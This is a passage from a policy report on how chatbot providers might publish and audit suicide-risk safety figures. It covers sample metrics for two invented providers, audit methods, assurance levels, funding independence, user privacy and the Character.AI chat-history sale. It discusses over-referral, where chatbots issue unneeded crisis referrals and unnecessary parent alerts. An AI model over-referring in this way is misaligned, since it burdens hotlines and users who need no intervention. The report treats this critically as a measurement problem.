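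Publishing the figures could also reward companies for unneeded referrals, especially if the law requires only a referral count. Common Sense Media, whose testers received many unneeded referrals, suggested that teenagers who see them constantly may stop reading them. Unneeded referrals could also burden hotlines. When texts and chats to 988 jumped in June and July 2024, waits grew and the share answered fell, according to GAO.

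A company that has to publish its false alarms can't hide over-referral, but nobody has shown that publishing them is enough to prevent it. A company that fears lawsuits over missed referrals may accept a high false-alarm rate. Researchers also don't know how much harm an unneeded referral does, so they can't say how many are acceptable to prevent one missed referral.

Finally, readers may misunderstand the figures, as some did with OpenAI's. But a crisis service can publish weak results and keep improving. The 988 line published unflattering results for years while its answer rate for calls rose. The rise may not be due to publication, because the federal government also awarded more than $1.1 billion to the network's administrator and the states.

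### A sample report for two invented providers

Larch is a general-purpose chatbot and Rowan is a companion app. Both use the same definitions, and "high risk" means levels 4 and 5 of the C-SSRS. The figures cover one year.

| | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1 billion | 20 million |
| At-risk conversations | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Share of at-risk conversations at high risk | 10% | 40% |
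| Crisis referrals shown | 900,000 | 279,000 |
| Failure rate, all at-risk conversations | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Failure rate, high risk | 8% | 5% |
| Failure rate, lower risk | 2% | 1.5% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 10% |
| False alarms per 10,000 conversations without risk | 2 | 50 |
| Test answers that fail at the start of a chat | 3% | 3% |
| Test answers that fail after 100 messages | 9% | 4% |
| Teenagers with a linked parent account | 10% | 40% |
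| Due alerts delivered within an hour | 90% | 60% |
| Alerts later judged unnecessary | 5% | 35% |
| Users who answered the follow-up survey | 8% | 35% |
| Respondents who had contacted someone | 50% | 30% |
| Confirmed serious incidents | 3 | 9 |
| Held-back test: failures in 1,000 at-risk scripts | 6% | 5% |
| Held-back test: unneeded referrals in 1,000 difficult harmless scripts | 4% | 30% |

Larch has the lower overall failure rate, but Rowan fails less often at both levels of risk. Rowan's overall rate is higher only because a far larger share of its at-risk conversations are high risk. If that share were 20% at both companies, the failure rate would be 3.2% for Larch and 2.2% for Rowan.

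Rowan also misses fewer people, but it raises false alarms 25 times as often. Similarly, in the held-back test, it gave unneeded referrals in 30% of the harmless scripts. On the at-risk scripts, the gap between 6% and 5% could be chance. The difference after 100 messages is much larger, which suggests that Larch should look there first.

Larch delivers a larger share of its due alerts on time than Rowan does, but few of its teenagers have linked accounts. If linked teenagers are as likely to be at risk as others, a parent receives a timely alert in about 9% of all serious cases at Larch and 24% at Rowan. However, Rowan also sends parents many unnecessary alerts.

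The survey results (50% for Larch and 30% for Rowan, where higher is better) can't be compared because so few Larch users replied that Larch's true share could be anywhere from 4% to 96%. Rowan's nine incidents could reflect worse protection, users at higher risk, or an easier way for families to report harm.

A regulator with only the referral counts would know that Larch showed about three times as many notices as Rowan. With the full page, the regulator could ask Larch why its answers get worse in long conversations and Rowan why so many of its alerts are late or unnecessary.

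## Who can check the figures, and at what cost to privacy

Larch's failure rate of 2.6% is useful to a regulator only if it is accurate. Outsiders can check such a figure in several ways, but some of the best require strangers to read what people told a chatbot in a crisis.

The weakest check is a published method. If Larch explains how it chose its conversations, readers can notice, for example, that it calculated its miss rate only from chats someone had already flagged. But they can't tell whether Larch's staff followed the method, and a company could describe a perfect method and still invent its figures.

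An accountant can trace the figure back to the company's records and repeat the calculation, which would catch logging errors, wrong formulas and totals that don't match the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers and auditors in other industries give either "limited" assurance or the stronger "reasonable" assurance. Even reasonable assurance may not cover the labels, which EY's opinion on Meta's figures explicitly excluded.

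Independent clinicians can check the company's labels by reading a sample of chats in a secure setting, without seeing how each one was labeled. Suppose Larch's reviewers read 1,000 at-risk conversations and found a failing response in 26. The clinicians reread those 26, mixed in with a random 200 of the 974 that passed. They agree about the 26 but find failing responses in six of the 200 (3%). That implies about 29 more failures among the 974, which brings the total to 55 and the failure rate to 5.5%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.7% to 8.9%, but even the low end is well above the 2.6% that Larch's reviewers found.

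The gap could also mean that the clinicians are stricter than Larch's reviewers, so at least two clinicians should read each chat and apply the written standard Larch uses. They would still miss any chats that Larch removed before they drew their sample.

### An example with 500 planted conversations

An auditor can avoid reading real chats by planting invented ones, whose true label is known in advance. Suppose clinicians write 500 at-risk conversations, testers hold them with Larch through ordinary accounts, and Larch's records show that the system flagged 400. The estimated recall is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%, with a 95% interval of:

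**0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500) = 0.80 ± 0.035**

The recall is therefore probably between 76.5% and 83.5% for conversations like these. The formula assumes that the 500 results are independent. If the clinicians wrote only 50 scripts and the testers used ten versions of each, all ten versions of a script might succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the interval would widen to about 69–91%.

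Larch itself reported a miss rate of 30%, or a recall of 70%. That is below the auditor's interval, but both figures could be right if hints are more common in real at-risk conversations than in the planted ones. Suppose 400 of the planted conversations include an open statement of suicidal thoughts, and the system flags 90% of them (360). The other 100 include only hints, and the system flags 40% of those (40), so recall on the planted set is 80%. If hints make up 40% of real at-risk conversations instead of 20%, recall for real users is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%, or 70%.

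The auditor should therefore publish recall separately for open statements and for hints. To combine them into one figure for real users, somebody still has to read a sample of real chats to find out how common each kind is. Real users may also write in ways the clinicians did not think of.

Planted conversations would reveal whether a company exaggerates its recall on clear cases. They can also expose faulty logs, because every referral the testers saw on screen should appear in the company's records. But a company that recognized the testers' accounts could use a more sensitive classifier for them. Reviewing 400 flagged chats at three minutes each would also take 20 hours of reviewers' time, so the auditor should spread the chats over several weeks to avoid delaying help for real people.

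The strongest check is an inspection by a regulator with the legal power to demand records and question staff. An inspector could find deleted cases, a second and less flattering set of figures, or an instruction to mark doubtful answers as acceptable, all of which the weaker methods would probably miss. But even an inspector can't recover a figure the company never measured, and a regulator without clinicians might not recognize a mislabeled case.

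### How much confidence an audit gives

An audit can combine several of these methods. Brundage and colleagues wrote their framework for AVERI, an organization that promotes independent audits of AI companies. It covers safety and security in general, and it lists the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. Each audit has one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
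|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
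| AAL-3, high | Several years; authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

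For figures on suicide risk, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most. AAL-1 auditors largely accept the company's statements, so they could test Larch's answers but not confirm its failure rate in real conversations. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations, so they could recalculate the failure rate and might notice if Larch had published only its best quarter. They would still assume that Larch was not actively deceiving them.

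A million dollars is a small expense for OpenAI but could be too much for a small companion app. Checking only three or four figures should cost much less than an audit that also covers cyberattacks and model theft, although the framework gives no price for such a narrow audit.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that changing a filter's threshold or sending some users to a different model can greatly alter a system's safety. They want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when they change. If Larch replaced its classifier in June, it could no longer use the recall figure an auditor had verified in March.

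### Who pays the evaluators

AI companies have an obvious reason to fund the auditors and testers who need money. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because an auditor may still fear losing future work. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. That limit may be hard to meet with so few leading AI companies. At AAL-3, the framework requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

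Common Sense Media's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and several philanthropies among its funders. The institute acknowledges on its website that some funders make products it tests, and says it keeps "complete editorial independence over published results". Common Sense Media says the institute started with an annual budget of $20 million and that funders have no say in its operation or research, according to a CNN story carried by KRDO. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI also announced joint support for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI.

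The Youth AI Safety Institute's ratings don't suggest simple favoritism. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* called on OpenAI to pause marketing the product. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that Common Sense Media had earlier rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". Claude's milder rating could reflect a safer product, and funding doesn't easily explain ChatGPT's harsher one, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have ties to the institute.

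Funding could more subtly influence, for example, which products the institute tests first or which failures it counts as severe. The institute could address this by publishing how much each company gives, setting its pass marks before testing, and letting outsiders regrade a sample of answers.

Companies also pay to develop measurement tools. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network that will develop shared ways to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children (OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). Researchers may need this money, but they should not let a funder choose the metric they will later use to judge it.

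### What checking costs users

People may confide in a chatbot because they don't want anyone to know. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records. Users therefore share intimate details without a clear idea of how long the company will keep them or what it will do with them.

Most of the people whose chats an auditor reads may not be at risk. In the random sample from the Ash audit, clinicians read 600 conversations to find six at-risk ones, so the other 594 people also lost some privacy. Sampling more heavily from flagged chats reduces that number, but a larger share of the chats auditors read are then among the most sensitive.

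Secure settings limit what people reading the chats can take away. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", isolated environments where a few people can analyze confidential information. Auditors could also work at the chatbot company's offices or on monitored devices. These arrangements can prevent copying, but a stranger still reads the chat. They also need a rule for what to do if a clinician reads a three-week-old chat in which the user seemed to be in immediate danger.

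Asking for consent is fairer to users but can distort the figures. Suppose 0.1% of users are at risk. If a quarter of them agree to share their chats, and half of all other users do, 0.05% of the sample will be at risk, half the true figure.

Some users may also stop mentioning suicide if they learn that strangers might read their chats, just as some people avoid helplines because they fear being detained. If one in five at-risk users did this, Larch's count of them would fall by 20%. The company might present the drop as progress, although those users would be no safer and would have lost a chance to be referred to help.

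Auditors also need companies to keep records, since nobody can recheck a failure rate after the company has deleted the chats. But the longer a company keeps chats, the more likely they are to be leaked or sold. Deletion has drawbacks for families too. The Center for Humane Technology points out that the public knows about the chats of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, only because his family looked for them and then sued. One compromise is to remove names from a small audit sample, store it separately, and delete it after a fixed period. Removing names is not always enough, because a chat may still identify someone by mentioning a school or describing a family.

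### What aggregation and noise can protect

The published figures pose less risk because they are aggregates (totals or averages over many people). They can still reveal something about one person if the group is small. For example, if a school's chatbot figures show one at-risk student in a class, classmates might guess that it is the student who was absent that week.

The usual remedy is to suppress small counts, for example by withholding any number below five. But readers may be able to work out the missing number:

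| Language | At-risk teenagers |
|---|---|
| English | 30 |
| Spanish | 9 |
| Tagalog | 6 |
| Welsh | fewer than 5 |
| **Total** | **47** |

The first three rows add up to 45, so two of the teenagers used Welsh. To hide that, the company would have to withhold a second row or the total as well. Withholding small counts can also hide that the classifier is missing people. If it hardly works in Welsh, it will flag few Welsh speakers, and the company will withhold the number that might have revealed the problem.

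Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one person's data hardly changes the probability of any published result. To achieve it, the company adds random noise to each figure. A smaller value of the parameter epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection but requires more noise. With ε = 1, adding or removing one person can make a given result at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely.

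For a count of users, a standard method with ε = 1 adds noise between −3 and +3 about 95% of the time. This makes no practical difference to a count of a million at-risk users. But it could change the count of two Welsh speakers to five or minus one, and it would make a count of three serious incidents useless.

A count of conversations needs more noise because one person can have many. If the company counts up to 50 conversations per user, the noise must be 50 times as large, or about ±150. The guarantee also weakens with each new figure about the same people. After 12 monthly counts with ε = 1, the combined ε can reach 12, and the limit of 2.7 rises to about 160,000.

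None of these techniques corrects wrong labels or invented figures. They also protect only what the company publishes, so the original chats are still exposed if someone steals or buys them.

### The sale of Character.AI's chat histories

Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. The sale was to include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to registered minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

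Some of these users had discussed self-harm or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists. When two consumer groups tested one such character, it promised that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale in November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) explains that each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address and, for users the company had flagged, to risk scores. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could have resold the chats. In that policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for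 money. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first bid also depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent.

On December 2, Character.AI announced that a company called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) confirmed that the deal includes user accounts and chat data. Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

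Excluding minors improves on the original plan, but the exclusion may not cover children who registered as adults, or adults whose chats date from before they turned 18. The risk scores are a particular concern for transparency metrics, because a company has to record which users its system flagged to calculate its precision or recall, and that record becomes an asset in a bankruptcy. Companies could reduce the danger by keeping the totals and deleting individual users' scores once the audit is over.

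### A third party to hold the data

Participants at the Partnership on AI's workshop called for a trusted third party, which could hold chats from several companies. The same clinicians could then apply one definition of risk to all the chats, making the companies' failure rates comparable. A company also could not withdraw access after a critical finding, and the third party's copies would not go up for sale if the company went bankrupt.

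However, a single collection of crisis chats from every large chatbot would be a very attractive target for hackers, and lawyers might try to obtain the chats through the courts. A trusted organization can also misjudge what users will accept. Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service, faced a strong backlash after it shared "anonymous" data with a for-profit spin-off, as *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm* (2024) recounts.

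A safer version would leave the chats with each company and send the same team of clinicians to read a sample in each company's clean room. The clinicians would take out only their labels and counts. Researchers could not go back later to study the conversations in new ways, and the team would have to trust each company to show it the complete records. If a third party holds copies, its contracts should bar it from selling the chats and require it to delete them if it closes.
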